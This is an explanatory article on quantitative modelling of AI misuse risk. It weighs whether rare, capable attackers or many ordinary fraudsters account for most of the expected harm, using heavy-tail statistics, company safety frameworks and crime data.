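# Modelling AI misuse risk when a few rare actors cause most of the harm

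## What it means for a few actors to cause most of the harm

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A fraudster may have a chatbot write convincing emails that impersonate a bank, an extortion gang may use a coding model to find a way into a hospital's network, and a terrorist may ask for help with a pathogen. An actor is any person or organised group that attempts such misuse. Actors differ in capability (the skill, money, time and equipment they can bring to an attack) and in intent (their willingness to cause a given kind and scale of harm). Modelling misuse risk means estimating how much harm all actors together are likely to do, and how much of it a safeguard such as a refusal, an account ban or an identity check would prevent.

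The total harm from AI misuse may depend on very few actors. If one actor in ten thousand could do more damage than the other 9,999 combined, a study of typical misusers would miss most of the risk. People disagree about whether misuse follows this pattern, partly because they use "concentrated" to mean different things.

### The four factors

Analysts usually start by splitting the harm into parts that they can estimate separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use four. For one type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

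number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × severity of a success

where severity is the size of the harm from one event, in money or deaths. With invented numbers: 2,000 actors who each try five times a year make 10,000 attempts. If 1% succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000, the yearly harm is $5 million.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) merges the first two factors into a single count of attacks. It then adds up the results over all the routes to harm and subtracts the same sum without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two factors separate because AI can affect them for different reasons. It can make an attack worth trying for people who would not otherwise have bothered, and it can let people who were already attacking work faster.

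Capability affects several terms in the product. Money and time allow more attempts, and skill raises both the chance of success and the damage that follows. The effect on success can be large because both groups of modellers assume that an attack succeeds only if every required step does. In a six-step attack, an actor who manages each step half the time succeeds in about 1.6% of attempts, while one who manages each step 90% of the time succeeds in 53%. The second actor is less than twice as good at any single step but succeeds 34 times as often. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also accounts for persistence. In its hypothetical case of pathogen synthesis, the chance of success depends on how much time the actor spends on the attempt, which varies between actors.

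Intent mostly determines which actors are counted, but it also affects severity, since a gang that wants a ransom has reason to do far less harm than someone who wants mass death would attempt. Murray, Quarks and colleagues sort attackers into five levels, from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They infer what attackers want from their level and the type of attack, rather than estimating intent separately. This seems workable for ransomware, where the business model is well known, but it works less well for a trained biologist with a grudge, whose intent can't be inferred from their capability.

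Filling in the formula with averages can understate the harm when a few actors cause most of it, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the factors are unrelated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that most current models assume independent parameters and that this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. The same applies to people. Suppose 990 novices each make one attempt with a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of damage, and ten experts each make one attempt with a 50% chance of causing $10 million. The expected harm is about $50 million. Multiplying the average chance of success by the average damage and the number of actors gives only $1.6 million, roughly a thirtieth of the true figure, because it ignores that the actors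 most likely to succeed also cause the most damage.

### Three kinds of concentration

The claim at issue for AI misuse is that a few actors cause most of the harm. Criminologists who report that crime is concentrated usually mean that a few people commit most of the offences, and insurers who report that losses are concentrated usually mean that a few events cause most of them. Each of these three claims can be true of a population without the other two. The table below gives four invented populations of 100 actors, in which every offence succeeds and counts as one event.

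| Invented population | Offences by the 5 most active actors | Harm from the costliest 5% of events | Harm from the 5 most harmful actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty repeaters: 5 actors commit 40 offences each, at $1,000; the other 95 commit one each, at $20,000 | 68% | 14% | 10% |
| One big hit each: all 100 commit 20 offences, of which 19 cost $1,000 and one costs $81,000 | 5% | 81% | 5% |
| Busy professionals: 5 actors commit 10 offences each, at $5,000; the other 95 commit one each, at $1,000 | 34% | 10% | 72% |
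| One disaster: all 100 commit one offence; 99 of these cost $1,000 and one costs $1 million | 5% | 91% | 91% |

The petty repeaters would account for many of the offences in a police database but very little of the total harm. Where everyone has one big hit, a handful of events causes most of the losses, but no actor is worse than any other, so removing any five people removes 5% of the harm. Something like this could happen if luck decided which attacks spread. The busy professionals are the least obvious case. They commit a minority of the offences and none of their events stands out, but each of them commits ten times as many offences as an ordinary actor and does five times the harm with each one, which makes them fifty times as harmful. People who worry about AI and pandemics have the disaster population in mind, and its number of offences per person would look normal.

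So evidence for one kind of concentration does not carry over to another, and most of the available loss data concern events. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, worked from a commercial database of 132,126 cyber events at 49,495 organisations. Those organisations are the ones the events affected. The standard insurance model that they build on adds up a random number of losses of random size, and it has no term for who did it, since an insurer can price a policy without knowing. (Only 3,792 of the events came with the loss figures and company details they needed, which gives some idea of how thin such records are.)

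Within those limits, cyber losses look heavily concentrated in a few events. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) reports a mean loss of $19.05 million and a median of $0.50 million for 963 malicious data breaches, so the cheaper half of the breaches accounts for at most about 1.3% of the total loss. This concentration depends on what counts as an event. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) attributes the real tail risk to incidents that hit many companies at once, and a database with one row per company would split such an incident into many moderate losses.

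### Heavy tails and the Pareto formula

A distribution is heavy-tailed when its largest values are large and frequent enough to contribute much of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed, and so are many kinds of loss. Human height is not, because the tallest 1% of people account for barely more than 1% of everyone's combined height.

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x falls in proportion to a power of x:

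P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The number α is the tail exponent, and the smaller it is, the heavier the tail. Doubling the size threshold leaves a quarter as many events above it when α = 2, and half as many when α = 1. A power law that holds exactly from some minimum size upwards is called a Pareto distribution.

The concentration share is the fraction of all harm that comes from the top given fraction of events or actors. For a Pareto distribution it has a neat form. Call the minimum size m. The fraction of events larger than x is p = (x/m)^(−α), and when α is above 1 those events carry a fraction (x/m)^(1−α) of the total. Eliminating x leaves

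share of the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α)

For the top 1%, p is 0.01, so with α = 3 the share is 0.01^(2/3), or about 5%. The other figures are calculated the same way.

| Tail exponent α | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 53% |

The top 1%'s share of the harm rises steeply as α approaches 1. It is about a fifth when α is 1.5 and two thirds when α is 1.1, and a small dataset may be unable to distinguish between those two values. The familiar rule that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects corresponds to an α of about 1.16.

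In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman derives the same formula for wealth but writes it with the density exponent, which equals α + 1. His figure of 1.80 for the intensity of wars is therefore a tail exponent of 0.80, and mistaking 1.80 for α would make an extreme case look moderate. Newman also points out that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Usually only the values above some threshold do, and "the top 1%" in the formula then means the top 1% of events above that threshold.

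The formula measures how concentrated harm is among actors only if its input is the total harm each actor causes. The published exponents for cyber losses describe harm per event, so they show how concentrated harm is among events.

The formula stops working when α is 1 or less, because the mean is infinite. Any actual set of losses still has an average, but it never settles as more data are added. The largest of n events grows roughly as n^(1/α), so with α = 0.7, a dataset ten times as long will typically contain a largest event about 27 times as large. That event typically raises the average by a factor of about 2.7, and the next tenfold increase in data does the same again. As the data accumulate, the top 1%'s share of losses approaches 100%.

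Nobody can lose an infinite amount of money, and one might think that this disposes of the problem. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, take up the objection and answer that such models often fit the data better, and that putting a cap on them can give varying or misleading results. A worked case makes the point. Let losses start at $1,000 and follow a power law with α = 0.7, cut off at $1 billion. The mean is about $145,000. Move the cut-off to $1 trillion and the mean becomes about $1.2 million, eight times as much, though hardly any event in a realistic dataset would look different. The expected loss then rests on a judgement about the worst event possible. The range is not exotic, either: Chen and Wang cite studies that put the tail exponent of cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, and others that put casualties in pandemics below 1. (How statisticians fit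 such tails is a subject for later.)

### A curve that looks the same

The lognormal distribution is a natural alternative to the power law here, because the harm from an attack is a product of factors. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows the bell curve, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. A lognormal can also be very concentrated. If its mean is 38 times its median, as in the data on malicious breaches, the top 1% of events account for about 65% of the total, almost the same share as in a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1.

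The Pareto and lognormal distributions differ clearly only far into the tail. Among events in the top 1%, the share that are at least ten times the size needed to enter that group is 7.9% under the Pareto and 7.4% under the lognormal. A record of 1,000 events has only ten in its top 1%, too few to tell these shares apart. The share at least a thousand times the entry size is about one in 2,000 under the Pareto and about one in 19,000 under the lognormal. At a hundred thousand times the entry size, the shares differ by a factor of roughly 1,500.

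A lognormal resembles a Pareto distribution whose exponent slowly rises further out in the tail, so it eventually falls away faster than any power law (*Gibrat's law for cities*, 2009). Enough observations in the tail make it possible to tell the two apart, but *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (Virkar and Clauset, 2012) finds that a lognormal can imitate a power law over a wide range of sample sizes. The problem gets worse when records give only size brackets. The choice of distribution may hardly matter for describing past losses, but it matters a great deal for extrapolation, because curves that agree everywhere in the data can differ enormously in their predictions of large, rare events (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, 2007). For cyber catastrophes, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* concludes that a proper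 test would need many more cases than the literature contains.

### Where the expected harm lies

Decision-makers would like to know the expected annual harm, which is the average over all possible years, including those with a very rare disaster. Suppose that AI misuse adds $5 billion a year in ordinary fraud and extortion, and also brings a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that costs $5 trillion. Each contributes $5 billion to the expected annual harm. Yet a fifty-year record would have a 95% chance of containing no disaster, and an analyst working from that record would attribute all of the harm to the ordinary offenders. Fifty years without a disaster would also be compatible with an annual chance of one in a hundred, in which case the disaster would account for ten times as much expected harm as everything else, or one in a hundred thousand, in which case it would account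 for about 1% as much.

Jackson and colleagues observe that AI risk models can't be checked against records the way an actuary checks a flood model, because the catastrophes the models describe have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. The more ordinary harm is not well measured either. Anterola and colleagues rely on an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while the losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. People who study misuse therefore disagree about whether most of the expected harm comes from the many actors or the few, and about whether anyone can measure it.

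## The view that rare, capable attackers dominate the risk

Some researchers and AI developers think most of the expected harm from AI misuse comes from a few disasters that have not happened yet. They accept that fraud and extortion are far more common, but think one successful attack, most likely with a pathogen, could do more damage than decades of ordinary crime. They also think very few people would ever attempt such an attack.

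### Bostrom's argument from large numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential argument for this view before today's chatbots existed. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) imagines a history in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Some people would want to use one, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom calls them "the apocalyptic residual", meaning actors who "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". They may be a tiny fraction of humanity, but that could still be hundreds of people.

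Bostrom thinks this "almost follows from the law of large numbers", and the arithmetic is short. If N people have the means to cause a disaster, and each independently has a chance q of wanting to, the chance that at least one of them wants to is

1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose q is one in a million. The chance is then 0.1% with a thousand able people, 63% with a million, and 99.995% with ten million. Halving q would lower that last figure only to 99.3%. The weakness of this calculation is that nobody has measured q. If it were one in a billion, ten million able people would give a chance of only 1%.

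Bostrom's argument implies that a handful of attackers dominate the risk only where one success can do almost unlimited damage. He compares two weapons that would each take a semi-skilled team of five a year to make. If the weapon is one small nuclear device, he thinks most cities would probably survive. If it is a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilization to collapse within a few years, because only one team has to succeed. Where bombs are easy for everyone to make, he expects hundreds of people to destroy a city each, so no single attacker causes most of the harm.

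Bostrom calls it an open question whether such a technology exists, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the related claim that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage. He says he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. This is a fair objection to claims of a steady trend, but it has less force against the idea of a sudden threshold, since damage could stay flat for decades before someone crosses it.

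### Ability and motive

In Bostrom's example, the bombs need no skill, and attackers are rare only because few people want to destroy a city. For AI misuse, skill matters too. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that mass destruction takes both ability and motive, which correspond roughly to capability and intent. He suspects that people who have one tend to lack the other. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career, and so a lot to lose.

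Amodei names three exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. None of them used a contagious agent because, Amodei argues, even they lacked the ability. He fears that AI will give this ability to people who already have the motive. Even if the wish to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, he writes, "it only has to materialize once." How far AI supplies the missing ability depends on which attackers gain most from it.

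Amodei also gives what he considers the best objection to his own view. People who commit mass violence may not want to use biological weapons, which could infect the attacker and are hard to aim at particular victims. Months of careful work may also take more patience than most of them have. He replies that this is "very flimsy protection", because motives change and some terrorists are patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were. He would bet against an attack happening immediately after one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over millions of people and a few years. This is Bostrom's calculation with time added, and it has the same unknown q. The essay does not estimate how many people have the motive.

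Specialists on terrorism tend to put more weight on that objection. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (May 2026) argues that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026) expects the effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Both describe what most groups do, so people who hold the rare-attacker view can accept these claims and still worry about the exceptional group. However, a strong general preference for simple weapons is still a reason to think q is small.

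Some recorded misuse involves skilled people. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This weakens the assumption that trained biologists can be left out of the count of potential attackers, though supporting weapons development is far from carrying out an attack, and the scientists may not have wanted to create a weapon.

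### Severe harm in the companies' frameworks

The leading AI companies have organised their safety frameworks around harm on this scale. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a framework for mitigating "catastrophic risks". Version 3.0, released in February, turned some earlier promises into recommendations for the whole industry. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic still commits to strong protections once its models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Amodei says models become worrying when they could take someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of producing a weapon.

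OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks a risk only if the harm would be sudden or impossible to remedy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) assesses whether a model would help actors with low to moderate resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

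These definitions determine which harms count. Cybercrime may cost about $500 billion a year worldwide, according to an estimate that Anterola and colleagues use. That would reach OpenAI's dollar figure, but the total accumulates from a great many separate crimes, so a company that watches for sudden disasters could miss a rise in it. The thresholds show what the companies have chosen to guard against, but they aren't evidence that disasters make up most of the expected harm. A company might reasonably put irreversible harm first even if it thought most of the expected harm came from smaller incidents.

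### Why small differences in skill multiply

Attackers who want mass death would be rare, and the most skilled of them should matter much more than the rest. Small advantages at each step multiply, as in the earlier six-step attack, and the gap widens as steps are added. If an attack has ten necessary and independent steps, an attacker who completes each one half the time succeeds in about 0.1% of attempts (0.5^10). An attacker who completes each one 90% of the time succeeds in about 35% (0.9^10), or roughly 350 times as often.

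If 1,000 novices at the lower level and ten experts at the higher level each try once, the expected number of successes is about one for the novices and about three and a half for the experts. The experts are 1% of the attackers but account for 78% of the expected successes.

This alone can't produce a heavy tail, because nobody succeeds more than 100% of the time. The tail appears if more skilled attackers also do more damage when they succeed. Suppose that each completed step doubles the harm and that the attack ends at the first failure. An attacker whose chance per step is p then has a chance p^k of doing at least 2^k times the minimum harm. This is a power law with a tail exponent of

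α = −ln p / ln 2

α is 1 for the novices and about 0.15 for the experts. (An exponent that low can't hold indefinitely, because eventually there are no more steps.) The table shows who causes attacks of different sizes under these assumptions.

| Harm, compared with an attack that fails at once | Expected attacks by 1,000 novices | Expected attacks by 10 experts | Experts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
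| Any size | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| At least 32 times (5 steps) | 31 | 5.9 | 16% |
| At least 1,000 times (10 steps) | 1 | 3.5 | 78% |
| At least 1 million times (20 steps) | 0.001 | 1.2 | 99.9% |

Someone who studied only the most common attacks in this population would learn almost nothing about the experts. The doubling rule is invented, and it fits some attacks better than others. An intruder in a computer network may reach more machines with each step, whereas someone who completes nine of the ten steps towards a weapon may still have no usable weapon.

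Changes to other factors in the chain compound in the same way. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how smaller wars affect catastrophic terrorism, uses a formula similar to the four-factor one but treats attempts as a single term. If attempts, success rate and severity each rose by half, expected harm would more than triple.

### Where the multiplication breaks down

The 350-fold gap depends heavily on the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. Suppose a novice has a skilled helper on one attempt in ten and completes each step 95% of the time on that attempt, but only 45% of the time on the other nine. The average is still 50% per step, but the novice now succeeds in about 6% of attempts instead of 0.1%, and the expert is only about six times as likely to succeed. This counts against the view only if any novice might find such a helper, because if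 the same few people always have one, they are capable actors and harm is still concentrated among them.

Retries also narrow the gap. An attacker with a 50% chance at each step raises it to 87.5% with three tries, and completes all ten steps 26% of the time. The expert with three tries per step succeeds 99% of the time, which is less than four times as often. Retrying is easy for a fraudster who only has to rewrite an email, but much harder when a failure wastes months of work or attracts the police. The multiplication argument should therefore hold better for elaborate physical attacks than for most cybercrime.

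A single very hard step can cap everyone's chance of success while leaving experts far more likely to succeed than novices. Bostrom points out that real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of fissile material, which is difficult to produce, and no amount of skill at the other steps makes up for not having it. Suppose one of the ten steps succeeds 1% of the time for everybody. The novice's chance of completing the attack falls to about 0.002% and the expert's to about 0.4%, so the expert is still about 200 times as likely to succeed.

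So a bottleneck leaves the harm from these attacks concentrated among the experts, but it can shrink that harm relative to other kinds. In the earlier example, ordinary fraud and a rare disaster each contribute $5 billion to the expected annual harm. If a bottleneck cut the chance of the disaster by a factor of 90, as it does for the expert here, the disaster would contribute about $56 million and fraud would make up nearly all of the total. Much of the disagreement about biological attacks is therefore about whether such a bottleneck exists and whether AI removes it. Amodei thinks advances in molecular biology have already made materials easier to get, and that expertise is the main barrier left.

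### What the view predicts

If rare, capable attackers dominate the risk, AI-enabled disasters should be few and very large, and everyday misuse should give little warning of them. Changes in the number of fraud cases or blocked accounts could then be poor evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. The most dangerous attackers should also be more skilled than the people who test the safeguards. Anthropic plans for this, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) anticipates attackers "more sophisticated than what we can simulate" with its existing methods.

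Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues make more specific predictions in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026). In a pre-mortem, people imagine a failure and ask what would have led to it. The paper examines mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major one. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). Some laws on frontier AI use the same figures.

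Casper expects the attack to involve either a poorly safeguarded closed-weight model, which users can reach only through its developer's service, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This excludes only closed models with good safeguards. An attack using one of those would be evidence against the prediction, provided that people had agreed beforehand on what counts as good safeguards. But the prediction is mainly about which model is used, so it could come true whether the attacker was a lone novice or a trained team.

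The size threshold matters too. Bostrom reserves "devastation" for events at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which is more than a billion people. An attack that killed 60 people would count as major under the Belfer definition, but it would be little evidence of whether anyone can kill millions. It might even resemble ordinary terrorism with some help from AI.

There is already some evidence on whether everyday misuse would give a warning. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Antonia Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, who recalled that the group began using AI years ago. Juelich, who also worked on the pre-mortem, says the group now uses AI in combat and daily operations. If the first major attack comes from an organisation like this one, its routine use of AI could leave investigators much more to find than a lone expert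 with no history of misuse would.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 only partly support this view. They were rare and enormously severe, as it would predict, but the hijackers used simple weapons. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from that threat in the 1990s, and that officials are repeating the mistake with AI. A few patient people who find an unguarded weakness can cause most of the harm without being the most technically skilled.

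A long period without a major attack would be weak evidence about this view. It would be more useful to know whether the largest past attacks came from unusually skilled actors, and whether those actors had already committed smaller attacks.

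## The view that most harm comes from many ordinary offenders

Proponents of the opposing view think that most of the harm from AI misuse comes from fraud, impersonation, extortion and sexual images made without consent, crimes that large numbers of offenders with ordinary skills already commit every day. They can accept that a catastrophe is possible, but they argue that ordinary crime is so common that a small increase in it would outweigh a small chance of disaster.

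Even a small rise in ordinary crime could match the expected harm from a rare disaster. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster added $5 billion to the expected annual harm. If cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, AI would have to raise it by only 1% to match that. If the chance of disaster were one in a hundred, AI would have to raise it by 10%. The argument therefore depends on how much crime AI adds.

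### Official totals and the share linked to AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The report labels 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) "AI related", and they account for $893 million (4.3%) of the reported losses.

The FBI applies the label when the information in a complaint refers to AI, so it could cover someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" platform whose owners used no AI. It will also miss most people who fell for a well-written email from a chatbot, because they have no way of knowing how it was written.

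| Crime type, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss | Complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 | 6.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | $123,000 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 | 0.4% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 | 0.4% |

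(The breakdown by crime type accounts for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI complaints, so the last column may be too low.)

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or a supplier to get a company to send money. Language models should be very useful for this, yet hardly any victims mention AI. Victims mention it most in investment fraud, where a fake video of a celebrity can make the use of AI obvious. Whether victims mention AI seems to depend on how visible it is to them at least as much as on how often offenders use it.

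Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the losses linked to AI, out of $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud in total. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be right, but there could be the same gap if most investment scams used no AI.

British figures have the same problem. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, estimates from a household survey that people in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, almost half of the crimes in its headline measure. In *Fraud*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2026) put the cost to the UK economy at £14.4 billion or more in 2023–24. Yet victims named AI in only 956 fraud reports in 2025–26, up from 193 the year before, according to the City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally. Some of that fivefold rise may come from victims who have learned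 to suspect AI. Losses in the 956 reports came to £9.6 million. For comparison, victims lost £879.8 million to investment fraud alone in 2025, according to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026).

ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* puts the European Union's 2025 losses from cyber-enabled fraud at $64.1 billion. None of these totals comes with a reliable estimate of AI's share.

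Money is also a poor measure of some of this harm. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which an offender threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. Victims under 20 filed 11,316 of them and reported losses of $1.3 million, or about $115 each. In a model that measured severity in dollars, those 11,316 cases combined would count as less harmful than eleven average business email frauds. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026) cites a 70% rise in one year in reports of children facing financial sextortion, and describes severe psychological effects.

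### Why cheaper attempts could add so much

The view also has a mechanism. AI cuts the cost of each attempt, so more people try, each of them tries more often, and smaller victims become worth attacking. A scam pays when

chance of success × amount taken > cost of the attempt

Suppose a fraudster spends $20 of labour on each conversation with a possible victim, and one conversation in 200 succeeds. The 200 conversations needed for one expected success cost $4,000, so a successful scam must bring in that much for the fraudster to break even. If a chatbot does most of the talking and the cost per conversation falls to $1, both the break-even amount and the money needed to get started fall to $200.

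Now suppose that 10,000 people could each lose $10,000 and a million people could each lose $500.

| | 10,000 wealthier targets | 1 million poorer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected takings per attempt | $50 | $2.50 |
| Profit per attempt at a cost of $20 | $30 | −$17.50 |
| Profit per attempt at a cost of $1 | $49 | $1.50 |
| Expected losses if fraudsters try everyone once | $500,000 | $2.5 million |

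Before the cost falls, only the wealthier group is worth approaching, and expected losses are $500,000. After it falls, both groups are worth approaching, and expected losses rise sixfold to $3 million. The average successful fraud shrinks from $10,000 to about $600, so an analyst who tracked only the average fraud would think the problem was easing.

Real fraudsters seem to use AI this way. The FBI describes investment scammers who generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. Europol reports that fraud centres increasingly use voice bots to screen victims, so human operators can spend their time on people who are likely to pay.

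Small losses can add up to more than larger ones. UK Finance (2026), the British banking association, counted 3.81 million cases of unauthorised fraud in 2025, such as purchases with stolen card details. These averaged about £185 and cost £703 million in total. The 248,070 cases in which fraudsters persuaded customers to send the money themselves averaged about £2,300 and cost £576 million. These larger frauds made up only 6% of the cases but caused 45% of the losses.

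The calculation assumes that the chance of success stays the same as attempts multiply. If people grow warier or filters improve, and the chance falls from 0.5% to below 0.2%, scamming the poorer group no longer earns back the dollar spent on each attempt. The same is true if money launderers keep two thirds of the takings, and AI may do little to reduce their fee. Some British figures are consistent with this more cautious view. UK Finance found that losses to scammers who impersonate banks, the police or other organisations fell by 12% in 2025, although voice cloning should have made that fraud easier. Computer misuse rose by 23% in the latest ONS survey but was still 54% below its 2017 level.

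Cheaper tools can evidently make large victims, and not only small ones, more attractive to criminals. Ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's data and demands payment, is an example. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018) found average payments of no more than about $2,000 for 12 of the 15 leading families of the time. Criminals then began to lease out ready-made ransomware, which lowered the barrier to entry, and many of them went after large companies. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) assembled later payment data, in which the average is about $900,000 per receiving address.

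### The marginal-risk test

A large total for crime doesn't show that AI caused much of it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a test for claims of this kind. They were writing about open-weight models and asked how much risk these add beyond closed models or older tools such as web search. They call this the marginal risk. The test has six steps:

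1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to that risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They also worked through two cases, one of which was the automated discovery of software flaws. They judged its marginal risk low because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use AI as well. That judgement concerned the models of early 2024 and shouldn't be applied to today's far more capable ones.

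For sexual images made without consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000. But users could adapt open image models to depict a specific person, and anyone could then run the adapted models on a laptop or phone without special skill. This is probably the best evidence that ordinary offenders cause most of the harm, because the baseline is clear, the victims are real and AI obviously lets more people offend.

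The evidence that AI has increased fraud is weaker. Losses reported to the FBI grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year, before chatbots were in wide use. From 2022 to 2025 they grew by about 27% a year. AI may still have contributed, since the pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom may explain much of the earlier growth, but the rise in losses after chatbots arrived isn't enough to show that it did.

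Others took up the test within months. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, set out the test's six steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) decides how much scrutiny a release needs by comparing the model with existing tools and closed models, and gives the most scrutiny to models that surpass the closed ones. It also notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, and that a comparison at release isn't enough because users may later remove a model's protections.

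The result of a marginal risk test can depend heavily on the baseline. If ten successive models each add 5% to the harm, each looks harmless compared with its predecessor, but together they add 63%. The test also gives more weight to harms that are already on record. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover risks nobody has thought of yet. Even for a known threat such as an engineered pandemic, the most direct evidence of marginal risk would be an attack. Someone who requires records before taking a risk seriously will therefore tend to conclude that fraud matters most, even if it doesn't.

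### Whether a few organisations run ordinary crime

A few independent actors can commit a large number of crimes. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, about a third of all losses reported to the FBI. The FBI attributes this fraud largely to organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. A scam compound with a thousand workers counts as a single actor that does enormous harm. According to ASIS International, Europol similarly describes the criminal network Black Axe as earning billions of euros a year through many small operations.

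Suppliers can be even more concentrated. Europol describes a network of seven people who rented out phone numbers from 40,000 SIM cards. Customers used the numbers to open more than 49 million online accounts for fraud, extortion and other crimes. Thousands of frauds depended on these seven people, who may have defrauded few victims themselves.

Ransomware has the best data on how proceeds are divided among criminal groups. The ten variants most often reported to the FBI in 2025 accounted for 56.8% of incidents and 49.8% of reported losses. The FBI also identified 63 new variants that year, and Europol observed more than 120 active brands. So a small minority of brands causes about half of the reported losses, but this is far less concentrated than one actor outweighing thousands. (The ten costliest variants could have a larger share than the ten most common.) The loss figures are weak, however,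 because they usually leave out lost business and some victims report no amount. The reported total of $32 million is far below the $1.1 billion in ransoms worldwide in 2023 that Cable and colleagues cite from the analysis firm Chainalysis.

Payment records avoid some of these problems. Cable and colleagues traced about $917 million in Bitcoin to 1,013 addresses. More than half of the money came through accounts that probably belonged to a single negotiating firm, so that firm's clients may skew the results. They also explain why a brand isn't the same as an actor. Operators write the ransomware and lease it to affiliates, who break into the victims' networks and keep most of the ransom. Affiliates of LockBit, once a leading brand, kept 80%. According to Europol, affiliates of Qilin, a dominant brand in 2025, keep 80% to 85%.

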